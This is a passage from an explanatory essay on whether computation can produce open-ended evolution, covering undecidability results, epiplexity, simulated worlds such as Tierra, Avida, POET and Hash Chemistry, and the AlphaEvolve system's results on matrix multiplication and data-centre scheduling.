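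They therefore propose a stricter standard, which they call strong open-ended evolution. Complexity must keep growing, and it must not fall back much along the way. If C is the measure and i comes before j in the sequence, then

C(nᵢ) ≤ C(nⱼ) + γ(j)

where γ(j), the permitted drop, must grow more slowly than the complexity itself. The string-lister fails because simple strings keep turning up among the complex ones. After an astronomical number of patternless strings, for instance, it prints a million zeros.

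They also require a measure that counts random strings as simple, so that a system gets no credit for noise. They use sophistication, a variant of sophistication that avoids an arbitrary cut-off, and busy beaver logical depth. Busy beaver logical depth reflects how long a short program needs to produce the object. Its scale is the busy beaver function, BB(j), which is the longest time that any halting program of at most j bits can run.

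### Why steady growth requires undecidability

They call an organism adapted at a given moment if a short program can work out the state of its environment from the organism's own state. Their main theorem is that if this happens infinitely often, and the adapted states show strong open-ended evolution, then no algorithm can calculate when those states will occur. This makes the problem undecidable, like the halting problem. Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

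The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that an algorithm could calculate the time of the ith adapted state for every i.
2. A single fixed program could then produce the ith adapted state from the number i.
3. Choose an i whose digits have no pattern, as is true of most numbers. The fixed program together with i is then close to the shortest description of the state, because i can be worked out from the state.
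4. In this description, i is the patternless data and the fixed program holds all the structure. The state's sophistication is therefore at most the length of the fixed program, plus a term that grows like log log i. For i = 2^40, log log i is about 5.
5. There are infinitely many such values of i, so the complexity keeps falling back to about this level. Its growth is therefore not steady, which contradicts the assumption.

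The theorem does not rule out running an open-ended system on a computer. Many ordinary programs have undecidable long-run behaviour, even though every step they take is computable. In an open-ended system, no algorithm can calculate the sequence of adaptation times. Undecidability is necessary for open-endedness but not sufficient, since a system can be undecidable without evolving anything.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues add that no algorithm can list any infinite subset of the adaptation times. But if the organism and its environment are both ordinary programs, an algorithm can make such a list by running both and trying every sufficiently short program on each of the organism's states until one outputs the matching state of the environment. So it seems that a program in a programmed environment can never show strong open-ended evolution by these measures. Either the organism or the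 environment would have to behave in a way that no program can reproduce.

This result supports the sceptic better than the Kolmogorov bound does, because it concerns structure and not just length. But it describes what happens over endless time, and it allows a system's structure to reach the size of the fixed program, which may be large, again and again. It also depends on the choice of measures. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that every adequate measure would give the same result, but they acknowledge a possible counterexample in an algorithm by Charles Bennett for generating strings that take a long time to compute. Sophistication also cannot be used to certify that a simulated world has become very complex. High-sophistication strings exist, but a theorem by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin implies that nobody can prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a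 certain limit, often no more than a few thousand bits.

### Chaitin's evolving programs

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues take their example of strong open-ended evolution from Chaitin, who wanted a mathematical model of Darwinian evolution in which he could prove theorems. The organisms in his model are programs, and it has a population of one.

1. Start with an empty string as the organism.
2. Choose a mutation at random. The mutation is itself a program, which takes the organism as input and outputs a new one. Short mutations are more likely, and each additional bit halves the probability.
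3. Keep the new organism if it gives a better approximation to the number Ω. Otherwise keep the old one.
4. Repeat from step 2.

Ω is the probability that a program made of random bits will eventually halt. Its digits have no pattern, and no program can calculate them all. Another version of the model rewards organisms for naming larger and larger numbers. *On Quantum Effects in a Theory of Biological Evolution* (2011) explains that such goals are appealing because evolution towards them is never exhausted. There is always a better approximation of Ω or a larger number to find, whereas the ones-counting program stops improving once it reaches a string of all ones.

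Chaitin also proved that his model is fast, needing roughly n² mutations, multiplied by a power of log n, to get n bits of Ω right. If mutations changed bits uniformly at random, the time would grow exponentially with n. In the version of the model that Hernández-Orozco and colleagues analyse, the ith organism in the sequence of improvements produces BB(i), whose busy beaver logical depth is i, so complexity rises with each improvement.

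No computer can run Chaitin's model, because comparing two organisms and choosing mutations with the right probabilities both require solving the halting problem. Chaitin assumes an oracle, an imaginary device that supplies the answers. The model therefore cannot show that a fixed program can keep inventing without end, since its fitness function contains an inexhaustible source of information that no designer could have written. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues defend the model as a picture of nature by comparing the biosphere to a huge parallel computer that keeps approximating the answers. Extinction shows that an organism has failed to adapt, but nothing shows in advance that it will keep adapting, just as nobody can be sure that a program will halt until it does. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) proposes, more boldly, that higher-order systems simulate lower-order ones and solve problems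 that are undecidable for the lower-order systems. Both accounts are analogies, and nobody has shown that any living thing can do what the oracle does.

A version that a computer can run cannot keep the endless goal. Hernández-Orozco, Kiani and Zenil (2017), in *Algorithmically probable mutations reproduce aspects of evolution*, evolved small grids of zeros and ones towards a target grid, a generalisation of the ones-counting problem. They estimated how simple each possible mutant was and made the simpler ones more likely. This reduced the number of mutations needed to reach targets with some structure, but they did not count the time taken to calculate the probabilities, which was the most demanding part of the computation. The run also ended when the grid matched the target. The experiment is evidence that favouring simple mutations can speed up a search in a structured world, but not that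 the search can continue forever.

### Finite machines must repeat themselves

Strong open-ended evolution requires infinitely many possible states, which no real computer has. A machine with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. If it is deterministic and receives no input, it must return to an earlier state within 2ⁿ steps, and from then on it repeats the same cycle. Such a machine therefore cannot produce new things forever, whatever its program.

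This objection is correct, but it matters little in practice. At a billion steps a second, a machine with only 100 bits of memory could run for about 3,000 times the age of the universe before it had to repeat a state. It might repeat much sooner, but the argument doesn't show that it will. Life on Earth also has finite material to work with, but that doesn't mean evolution has stopped.

*Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms* (Adams, Zenil and colleagues, 2016) uses the objection to define open-ended evolution for finite systems. It divides a system into an "organism" and an "environment" and counts the organism as open-ended if it passes two tests. The organism shows unbounded evolution if its states, or the rules that govern them, take longer to repeat than is possible in an isolated system of the same size. It shows innovation if no isolated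 system with a fixed rule could produce its history. A closed deterministic machine fails by definition, so novelty has to come from contact with something outside the machine.

Adams and colleagues tried this on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules. An isolated row of w cells with a fixed rule must repeat within 2ʷ steps. The researchers let the organism's rule change over time, in three ways. In the first, the change depended on the organism's state and rule as well as on the environment. The program compared how often each three-cell pattern appeared in the organism's row and the environment's. If a pattern appeared in the organism and was at least as common there as in the environment,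 the program flipped the matching bit of the organism's rule. In the second, an environment of eight cells set the rule directly. In the third, each bit of the rule flipped at random with probability one half.

The table gives the percentage of sampled runs that Adams and colleagues counted as open-ended.

| Cells in organism | Fixed rule | Own state and environment, same size | Own state and environment, 2.5 times larger | Environment alone | Random changes |
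|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.02 | 28.14 | 42.47 | 7.42 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.41 | 8.64 | 10.43 | 2.76 |
| 7 | 0 | 1.06 | 5.34 | 0.7 | 0.00047 |

Rules set by the environment alone did best in the smallest organisms, but the results fell steeply as the organisms grew. When the rule also depended on the organism's own state, the results fell less, and larger environments improved them. Adams and colleagues concluded that only this mechanism, of the three, could be scaled up. Such feedback is common in biology, where genes affect a cell's state and that state switches genes on and off.

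These results fall far short of endless novelty. An organism of seven cells needed only to go more than 128 steps without repeating. Its changing rule gave it eight more bits of memory, and an environment of the same size added seven, so the whole system had about four million possible states. The organism went longer without repeating than an isolated row could because it was part of a larger machine, which must also repeat eventually. The experiment does suggest looking for long-lasting novelty in systems whose rules respond to what they produce.

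López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, took the undecidability theorem as a reason to look for mechanisms of undecidability. They simulated networks of 100 on-off switches for a million steps each and scored them on how much time they spent in a succession of different long cycles. Ordinary deterministic networks scored close to zero. Networks that occasionally switched between sets of rules or had conditional gates could score much higher, although rule-switching stopped helping when the wiring was uneven and the switches updated irregularly. These results only weakly support a link with undecidability, because the score is zero by definition for a network that settles into one cycle, all the alternatives introduced randomness, and a network with finitely many states is not undecidable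 in the strict sense. López-Díaz and colleagues describe the score as a candidate measure of one aspect of open-ended evolution.

### What a limited observer can learn

The Kolmogorov bound gives strange results when applied to a program like AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and became better than any human. The rules of chess fit in a few hundred bytes and AlphaZero's learning algorithm is also short, yet the finished network has tens of millions of parameters. By the bound, those parameters contain hardly any information beyond the rules, the algorithm and the random seed. Perfect play is simpler still, because a short program called minimax can find the best move by following every possible line to the end of the game, although this would take impossibly long, as Samuel had found with checkers.

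Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use this example to argue that the usual measures of information are wrong for learning because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. They say that computation can create information for an observer with limited power. Abrahão and Zenil had already shown that what counts as emergent can depend on the observer, but their observers differ in the formal theories they use rather than in computing power.

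Their measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that an observer can learn from data X within a time limit T. The observer looks for the program P that keeps the following total as small as possible, among programs that run within the limit:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and P(X) is the probability that it gives to the data. The second term is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data once the program has made its predictions. If P* is the best program, then

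- epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|
- time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity therefore measures learnable structure, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random. For 1,000 coin tosses, the best program assigns every string the same probability. That program is very short, so the epiplexity is tiny, and the entropy is about 1,000 bits. The same is nearly true of the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, a fixed formula that stretches a short seed into a long string. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is low, because the formula and the seed are enough to reproduce it, but an observer who lacks the seed and has limited time cannot tell it from coin tosses. Finzi and colleagues prove that such an observer finds almost maximal entropy in it and almost no structure. Turing's number scrambler was a program of this general kind, and its output had no structure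 that its audience could learn.

A better example of created structure is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three. These rules produce stable blocks, oscillators, "gliders" that travel across the grid and "guns" that fire streams of gliders. An observer with enough computing power can predict a distant future state by running the rules. An observer with less has to learn the kinds of object, how fast they move and what happens when they collide. Describing all this takes longer than stating the rules, so the weaker observer finds more structure in the same data. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence, and they argue for the AlphaZero case without measuring it.

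They did measure three one-dimensional cellular automaton rules. They ran each rule for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained neural networks to predict the final row from the first. To estimate epiplexity, they trained a second "student" network on the first one's output and added up the differences between the two networks' predictions during training.

- For rule 15, which produces regular patterns, the networks soon learned to predict the result almost perfectly. Both epiplexity and entropy were low.
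- For rule 30, which produces chaotic patterns, the networks made no progress. The entropy was as high as possible and the epiplexity was close to zero.
- For rule 54, which produces complex moving patterns, the networks improved slowly throughout training. The epiplexity was high and the entropy was moderate.

The three programs differ only in the eight bits of the rule, so the Kolmogorov bound is about the same for each. They also do the same amount of computing, but only rule 54 gave the networks much to learn. This is good evidence that epiplexity measures something that program length does not.

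Another experiment with rule 54 showed how much this depends on the observer. Some networks predicted the row 64 steps ahead directly, while others wrote out intermediate stages. At first the direct approach worked better, and its epiplexity rose with the networks' computing power. Above a certain threshold, writing out the stages worked better, and the epiplexity suddenly dropped. Finzi and colleagues think the networks had probably learned the short underlying rule and no longer needed to recognise the patterns it produced.

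A sceptic can object that epiplexity only measures an observer's ignorance. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, notes that the structure in simulated data can collapse if the learner receives the simulator's code. But code helps only people who have the time and computing power to run it. A person can learn the rules of chess and the minimax method in an afternoon and still play badly. NASA's engineers were in a similar position with their simulator, so the evolved antenna may have given them knowledge they lacked. Epiplexity would be hard to measure for a single antenna, because it describes data drawn from a probability distribution.

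The mathematics does not yet establish how much structure computation can create. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how far the epiplexity of a program's output can exceed the program's length, but they have not proved it. They do prove, given a standard assumption in cryptography, that the epiplexity of some data grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's size, though they admit this bound is very modest. Epiplexity also does not measure whether the structure is useful for a particular task.

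The structure may not be endless either. In their analysis, the epiplexity of a fixed dataset typically levels off as computing power grows, and with enough power it may fall, as it did for rule 54. For example, a powerful enough computer could replace AlphaZero's tens of millions of parameters with the short minimax program.

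## Do simulated evolving worlds keep producing new things?

Theorems about computation set no practical limit on how long a simulated world can keep producing new things, so researchers have had to build such worlds and watch them. Some have surprised their makers within an hour, but getting them to keep producing new things has proved much harder.

### Parasites in Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray built one of the best-known simulated worlds, Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) argued that simulations with a fixed set of genes and a fixed fitness function are dead ends, because their creatures cannot invent new ways to succeed. Tierra therefore has no fitness function. Its creatures are programs that copy themselves, and those that leave the most copies spread.

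Tierra's world is a block of memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote a single ancestor program, 80 instructions long. It finds its own beginning and end, works out its length, reserves that much free memory and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The creatures take turns to run. Once the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts killing creatures, mainly the oldest and those that make the most errors. Variation comes from randomly flipped bits and from instructions that occasionally misfire. A creature can write only to memory reserved for it, but it can read and run its neighbours' code.

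Creatures mark places in their code with short patterns of ones and zeros. A jump instruction leads to the nearest matching pattern, even if that pattern belongs to another creature. This made a series of new ways of life possible.

1. One flipped bit turned the pattern at the start of the copying routine into the pattern that marks a creature's end. A creature with this mutation measured its length as 45 instructions, so its offspring lacked the copying routine. They were parasites, which could reproduce only by running a neighbour's routine.
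2. Some creatures of 79 instructions were immune. When Ray put a parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and then died out.
3. Some parasites evolved ways around the immunity.
4. Hyper-parasites evolved that exploited the parasites. According to a later account by Ray (1995), when a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, control did not return to the parasite. Its processor instead received the hyper-parasite's location and length, and from then on it copied the hyper-parasite.
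5. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction and filled the memory with close relatives. Creatures then evolved that could reproduce only in groups, and cheaters invaded the groups.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which Ray's laptop ran in less than an hour. He hadn't programmed any of these strategies, but he had written the rule that let creatures run each other's code.

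Longer runs were less eventful. Ray's *Macro-Evolution* (1995) describes runs of up to 2.86 billion instructions. Creatures about 80 instructions long dominated for at least 178 million instructions, and in one run for 1.44 billion. Then, within one or two million instructions, creatures of 400 to 800 instructions replaced them. After that, long stable periods alternated with chaotic ones, but the dominant sizes stayed in roughly the same range. When Ray changed the rules to favour large creatures, their size usually levelled off in the upper hundreds. In one run, however, genomes grew past 23,000 instructions and showed no sign of levelling off.

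Simulated creatures can grow longer without becoming more complex. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish measured complexity by estimating how many instructions' worth of information each type of creature needed to behave as it did towards the others. In a run of 6 billion instructions, the longest creatures grew to 526 instructions, but complexity did not increase. The ancestor scored about 70, and the types that first appeared after 2 billion instructions scored between 26 and 44. Most of the extra length apparently made no difference to behaviour. Standish acknowledged that the run was not especially long and that the scores depend on what counts as behaviour. He also measured one type at a time, so he could have missed growth in the complexity of the whole community. Still, *Creativity in Evolution* also describes the innovations in Tierra and its relatives as "generally fairly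 restricted".

### How Avida evolved a complex function

Avida, a later system inspired by Tierra, adds rewards. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how evolution can produce features that depend on many parts working together. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else useful. A program earned extra processing time if it performed any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 binary digits.

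Avida's language had only one built-in logic operation, NAND, which gives 0 if both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Organisms had to build the other functions from it. The reward doubled with each additional NAND operation a function required, so the simplest functions multiplied an organism's processing time by 2 and the hardest, EQU, multiplied it by 32. EQU gives a 1 wherever two strings have the same digit. It takes at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

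| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more genotypes, about 21.5 million each on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned a reward. The middle row covers 36 different sets of rewards, and EQU evolved at least once under every set, so no particular simpler function, or pair of them, was necessary.

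Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful lineage mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th step. Of the 111 steps, including that one, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU more than halved the organism's fitness by destroying its ability to perform NAND, yet when the researchers undid that mutation, EQU stopped working. The first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions, and removing any one of 35 of them disabled the function.

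Defenders of intelligent design have argued that a feature that fails when it loses any part cannot evolve in small steps, because the early steps would be useless. *Evolving Complex Stuff* (The Panda's Thumb, 2004) used the Avida result as a counterexample, and it is a good one. When EQU first appeared, losing any of its 35 essential instructions would break it, but 22 of them had already been useful because simpler functions also needed them.

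Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by rewarding those simpler functions. They answered that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages, which is why EQU never evolved without them. Their results partly support both sides. The 50 failures fit Dembski and Marks's point that a successful search needs help from its scores. The 124 successes with rewards missing show that the scores did not prescribe a particular route, since populations found other routes to EQU when the researchers removed different steps.

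The experiment is weaker evidence of unending novelty. The final dominant organism in the traced population performed all nine functions, so it had no rewarded functions left to evolve. Standish reports that complexity in Avida increased when researchers gave the organisms a series of tasks, but that without such tasks both Avida and Tierra "peter out".

### Why novelty fades

The simplest explanation is Toffoli's, a fixed fitness function. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, agrees that a fixed rule for judging creatures leads to stagnation if the creatures do not affect each other. That does not fully explain Tierra, where a creature's success depended on its neighbours, which kept changing.

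Another explanation is that the parts available to evolution can do too few things. Taylor distinguishes three kinds of open-endedness, which he illustrates with simulated animals:

- *Exploratory*: new variations within a known range, such as a limb of a new length.
- *Expansive*: a new version of something familiar, such as walking in a world where creatures had only slithered.
- *Transformational*: something that requires a new concept, such as flight in a world where creatures had only moved over the ground.

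Taylor argues that competition between creatures can keep them exploring but does not enlarge the range of things they could become. In nature, that range is already enormous because physical parts have many properties at once. A structure that selection has favoured for one property can turn out to be useful for another. Most simulated parts have only the properties that someone programmed, a limit Bird and Layzell also saw in simulated sensors. Ray noted that instruction sets like Tierra's can express any computation, so Tierra had no shortage of programs that could have evolved, but there seems to have been no reason for most of them to survive.

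Standish reports a common view that the organisms in Tierra and Avida rapidly adapt to a fairly simple environment and exhaust its possibilities. *Creativity in Evolution* adds that designers had thought hard about how individuals reproduce but said little about how to build their surroundings. Ray tried to fix this by running a version of Tierra across the Internet, where he hoped natural variety would set off an explosion of new forms. According to Standish, Ray's team got creatures with more than one cell to persist despite mutations, but did not get complexity to grow. A varied environment may not help much unless creatures can benefit from the variety.

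Perhaps the runs have been too small. Life on Earth has had about 4 billion years and a whole planet, so it would be unfair to expect the same from a few billion computer instructions. However, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, report a discouraging result from Geb, a simulated world that passes some statistical tests of open-endedness. The complexity of its most complex individuals grew only logarithmically with the size of the world and the permitted size of their brains. If doubling the world adds one unit of complexity, adding ten units takes a world about a thousand times as large. More computing power would help such a system, but the amount needed would soon become very large.

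### Rewarding novelty itself

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, suspected that selection for a goal was part of the problem. A goal does not necessarily reward the stepping stones that lead to it, as the harmful mutation before EQU illustrates. They also cited biologists who think that complexity builds up largely by drift and that strong selection can prevent it. Their method, novelty search, ignores the goal and scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from the most similar behaviours seen so far:

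ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)] / k

Here, μ₁ to μₖ are the k behaviours closest to that of candidate x, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier novel behaviours. If k is 3 and the distances are 2, 3 and 7, the score is their average, 4. Candidates that score above a threshold join the archive, so a behaviour scores lower as others repeat it.

Lehman and Stanley tested this by evolving neural networks that steered simulated robots through mazes with dead ends close to the goal. One method rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, novelty search rewarded them for finishing far from where others had finished, and a third method gave them random scores. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal.

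| Reward | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Random scores | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

Novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average to solve the medium maze, compared with 56,000 for the method that rewarded closeness to the goal. In the hard maze, robots rewarded for closeness collected in the dead ends. Under novelty search, robots stopped earning points for reaching a dead end once it was crowded, which favoured robots that went somewhere else, even if that was further from the goal.

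The last column shows how much the walls contributed. With two of them removed, a robot could earn points by wandering into the empty space outside in a slightly new direction, and novelty search lost its advantage. The results also depend on how behaviour is described. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its final distance from the goal, robots in different parts of the maze counted as the same, and only 11 of 40 runs succeeded. A designer who gives up the goal therefore still has to decide which differences in behaviour count.

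Novelty search is a remedy for misleading goals, and it also evolved two-legged robots that walked further than those evolved for distance. But it does not remove the limits of the world it searches. Robots in an enclosed maze can finish in only a limited number of distinct places, and once they have reached them all, little novelty of that kind is left to find.

### Evolving the problems as well

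A fixed maze might run out of challenges, but a program could evolve new mazes. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) evolved obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers to cross. POET maintains many pairs, each with one course and one neural network that controls a walker.

1. It alters existing courses, starting from flat ground, to create new ones with gaps, stumps or rough terrain.
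2. It keeps new courses that seem neither too easy nor hopeless for the current walkers.
3. It trains each walker on its own course by trying random variations of its network and shifting the network towards those that do well.
4. Every so often it tries walkers on other courses, and a visitor that does better replaces the course's own walker.

An earlier method evolved mazes together with robots to solve them, but discarded any maze that no current robot could solve. POET can keep a course that is slightly too hard, because training may produce a walker that can cross it.

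Wang and colleagues report that POET's walkers crossed courses that were too difficult for walkers trained on them from scratch. Training walkers on a series of gradually harder courses leading straight to the same challenge also failed. Transfers between courses proved essential, and some of the best walkers had developed their skills on other courses, by routes nobody had planned. As in Avida, starting with a different task was often the best preparation for a hard one.

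POET comes closer than novelty search to an environment that grows with its inhabitants, but people supplied the kinds of obstacles. Wang and colleagues say that the process can continue only as far as the space of environments and the available computing allow. They also argue that truly open-ended evolution would eventually have to change the reward, since endless competition at one fixed task would never produce an intelligence that could write poetry. POET does not do this, because every course requires walking. *Enhanced POET* (2020), the follow-up, says that the original still struggled to balance creativity with optimization.

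### Hash Chemistry and ever-larger patterns

In Hash Chemistry, Hiroki Sayama addresses the shortage of possible things more directly. A hash function is a fixed formula that turns data of any length into a number that looks random, so it can score a single particle, a pair, or a pattern of thousands. If a cell can be any of 1,000 types, there are a million ways to fill two cells and 10^30 ways to fill ten. Sayama calls this expansion the "cardinality leap". When groups can compete as units, there is almost always a larger group to try, and some larger groups will score higher.

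In *Hash Chemistry* (July 2026), Horiguchi and Sayama review the models built on this idea and extend the latest. The original was slow, and its patterns stopped growing. In a version without spatial layout, patterns kept growing but lost diversity. In the latest version, a pattern is a connected group of cells on a square grid. The program picks two occupied cells at random, scores the patterns they belong to, and copies the higher-scoring pattern over the other with some mutations and missing cells. Horiguchi and Sayama report that this was the first model in the series to combine continuing adaptation, growth, diversity and interaction in space.

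In one new experiment, the two competing patterns were sometimes scored together, so the winner depended on the pairing. This allows circular relationships like rock-paper-scissors, where no pattern can beat all the others. Far more kinds of pattern appeared when about 40% of contests worked this way, but patterns stayed small when all of them did. Restricting contests to nearby patterns helped larger ones evolve. These results support the view that interactions between creatures can delay stagnation.

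Their other experiment kept the original rules and tested the effect of more space and time. On grids up to 300 cells wide, patterns settled at a size of two or three cells, although the number of different patterns that had appeared kept rising through 20,000 steps. On a grid 320 cells wide, in five of ten runs, a single pattern took over most of the copying and grew to tens of thousands of cells.

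The cause was mostly the way the program chose competitors. It picked cells rather than patterns, so a pattern with more cells entered more contests and had more chances to spread. On small grids, the edges cut off growing patterns before they could take over. When Horiguchi and Sayama joined opposite edges of the grid, runaway growth occurred in 29 of 30 runs, even on grids only 200 cells wide. The winner always ended up filling about 65% of the available space.

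This is sustained growth, but it is weak evidence of sustained invention. The growth stops when the world is nearly full, and average scores tended to fall as patterns got larger, so the largest patterns did not win by scoring better. Horiguchi and Sayama acknowledge that size is only a simple substitute for complexity. The steady supply of new small patterns is not conclusive either. With 1,000 types of cell, there are around a billion ways to fill three cells, so the count could rise for a very long time without anything interesting happening. The experiment also shows that a larger world can change what evolves without making it more varied.

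*A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, March 2026) reports 20 runs, each of 2 million steps, of a simulated world whose creatures eat one another. A basic measure of how long genes persist kept growing in eight runs, levelled off in four and was unclear in the other eight. No run passed a stricter test that discounts what chance alone would produce. De Pinho and Sinapayen conclude that the world is probably not open-ended, although they tested only genes, and the results for whole species might differ.

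### Four kinds of open-endedness

Packard and colleagues divide open-ended evolution into four kinds, known as the Tokyo categories after a 2018 workshop in Tokyo. The kinds differ in what keeps appearing, which can be interesting new types of entities and interactions, improvements in the ability to evolve, major transitions, or new meanings. They concluded that no artificial-life model had reached the open-endedness of living things, and de Pinho and Sinapayen made the same assessment seven years later. But there has been more progress on some of the four kinds than on others.

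Simulations have done best at producing new entities and interactions. Tierra's parasites and hyper-parasites count as examples for as long as new ones kept appearing. It is hard to judge whether new entities are "interesting", a word that Packard and colleagues admit is vague and subjective. They cite a very simple system by Arend Hintze, which keeps generating entities that are all different but statistically much the same.

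There is less evidence that simulated creatures keep getting better at evolving. Taylor argues that this is more likely if creatures carry their own machinery for copying and mutation, because the machinery can then evolve too. Tierra's creatures do carry their own copying code. Ray noticed that once parasites were common, their sloppy copying moved pieces of code between creatures, and evolution could continue even without flipped bits or misfiring instructions. The creatures had acquired a source of variation that Ray had not programmed. But this was one change in how they evolved, not a continuing series of improvements.

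A major transition occurs when things that reproduce separately combine into a whole that reproduces as a unit, as when single cells gave rise to animals. Hash Chemistry allows groups to compete as wholes, and in DISHTINY, a platform by Moreno and Ofria, cells evolved cooperative groups at several scales. In both, the designers had built in the possibility of higher-level units. Packard and colleagues say only that such groups might count as a version of a major transition. Natural evolution may not keep producing major transitions either. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, the biologists who introduced the idea, thought that Earth's major transitions could easily not have happened and that there might be no more.

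The clearest examples of new meanings come from outside simulated worlds. One is a web service where users' tags acquired new meanings as people combined them, and another is the changing vocabulary of patents. In both cases, people supplied the meanings.

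## What changes when a language model proposes the mutations?

Tierra and Avida mutated their creatures blindly, as most genetic algorithms do, flipping a digit or changing an instruction whether or not the result made sense. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, keeps the evolutionary loop but has language models write the changes. A language model is a neural network that has learned to continue text from an enormous amount of human writing, including computer code. Its suggestions usually make sense, so the search needs far fewer attempts. But the program now includes a model that learned from human work, which makes it harder to say whether the results exceed the programming.

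### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve's forerunner was FunSearch, which DeepMind published in 2023. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 20 lines and found new solutions to the cap set problem, a question about how many points a grid can hold with no three in a line. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files of up to hundreds of lines of code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues report in *AlphaEvolve* (2025) that FunSearch needed millions of suggestions from a small language model, whereas AlphaEvolve uses stronger models and needs only thousands.

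The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs a program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats this cycle:

1. The program database picks a parent program and several other programs as inspiration.
2. AlphaEvolve assembles a prompt, the text that the language model will respond to. It contains these programs, their scores, instructions, and any equations or papers that the user wants to include.
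3. The model proposes a change by quoting the exact lines to remove and writing their replacements.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the change to the parent, which produces a child program.
5. The evaluation function runs the child and scores it, often with easy tests first so that only promising programs go on to the expensive ones.
6. The child and its scores go into the database, which favours high scorers as future parents but also preserves variety.

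Novikov and colleagues illustrate the third step with a program that trains a neural network to classify images. The prompt shows an earlier version with 79.6% accuracy and the parent with 86.2%. The model proposes expanding the network from three blocks to six and replacing a training method called Adam with a variant called AdamW, which its output describes as "generally a better choice". A blind mutation could have made the same replacement only by luck. The model could propose it because people had invented AdamW, compared it with Adam and written about the results.

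Language models also largely solve the problem John Holland had with breeding FORTRAN programs, because a program usually still works after a model edits it.

In many of the mathematical experiments, the evolved program is a method of searching for the answer, not the answer. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer found so far. One slow, expensive suggestion from the model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. The user knows how to check an answer but may not know the method that finds it, whereas Ada Lovelace assumed that whoever orders a calculation knows the method.

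### Matrices, data centres and Kakeya sets

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, a basic operation in scientific computing and AI. Multiplying two 4 by 4 grids of numbers by the textbook method takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. For grids of complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, nobody improved on that count for 56 years, until AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48.

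AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error. Fifteen mutations turned it into a much better search program, which then found the 48-multiplication method. Some added random noise to encourage exploration. Others pushed the numbers towards whole or half values, which makes an exact method easier to find. Novikov and colleagues had asked in the prompt for nearly whole numbers, so they deserve some credit for that idea.

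The record covers only methods that can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. Novikov and colleagues note that other methods already used fewer than 49 multiplications. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025), the computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that one complex multiplication takes three ordinary ones. For matrices of ordinary numbers, the new method would therefore need between 50 and 144 multiplications, which is worse than Strassen's 49. Davis is probably right that the method has little practical value, but it can still be original.

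AlphaEvolve's engineering results are easier to value. Google's data centres have to decide which machine should run each job, and a bad choice can leave a machine with plenty of free memory but no processing power. AlphaEvolve evolved a new scoring rule from the one that Google was already using:

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

c is the share of a machine's free processing power that the job would use, and m is the share of its free memory. A machine where both shares are 20% scores −2.4, and one where c is 10% and m is 40% scores −4.75, so the job goes to the first. The rule favours machines where the job would take small and similar shares of both resources. Across all of Google's data centres, it recovers an average of 0.7% of computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), adds that the rule had already been in use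 for more than a year.

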